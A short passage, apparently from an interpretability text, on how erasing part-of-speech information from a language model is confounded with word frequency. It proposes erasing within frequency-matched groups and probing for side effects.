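Part of speech presents the same difficulty. A few very frequent words, such as "the" and "a", make up most occurrences of determiners, so erasing the mean of that class also removes information about those words. An experimenter could instead erase part of speech only within groups of words of similar frequency, and use probes to check which other properties became harder to read. If this still changes the model's predictions, that is better evidence that the model uses the concept itself.
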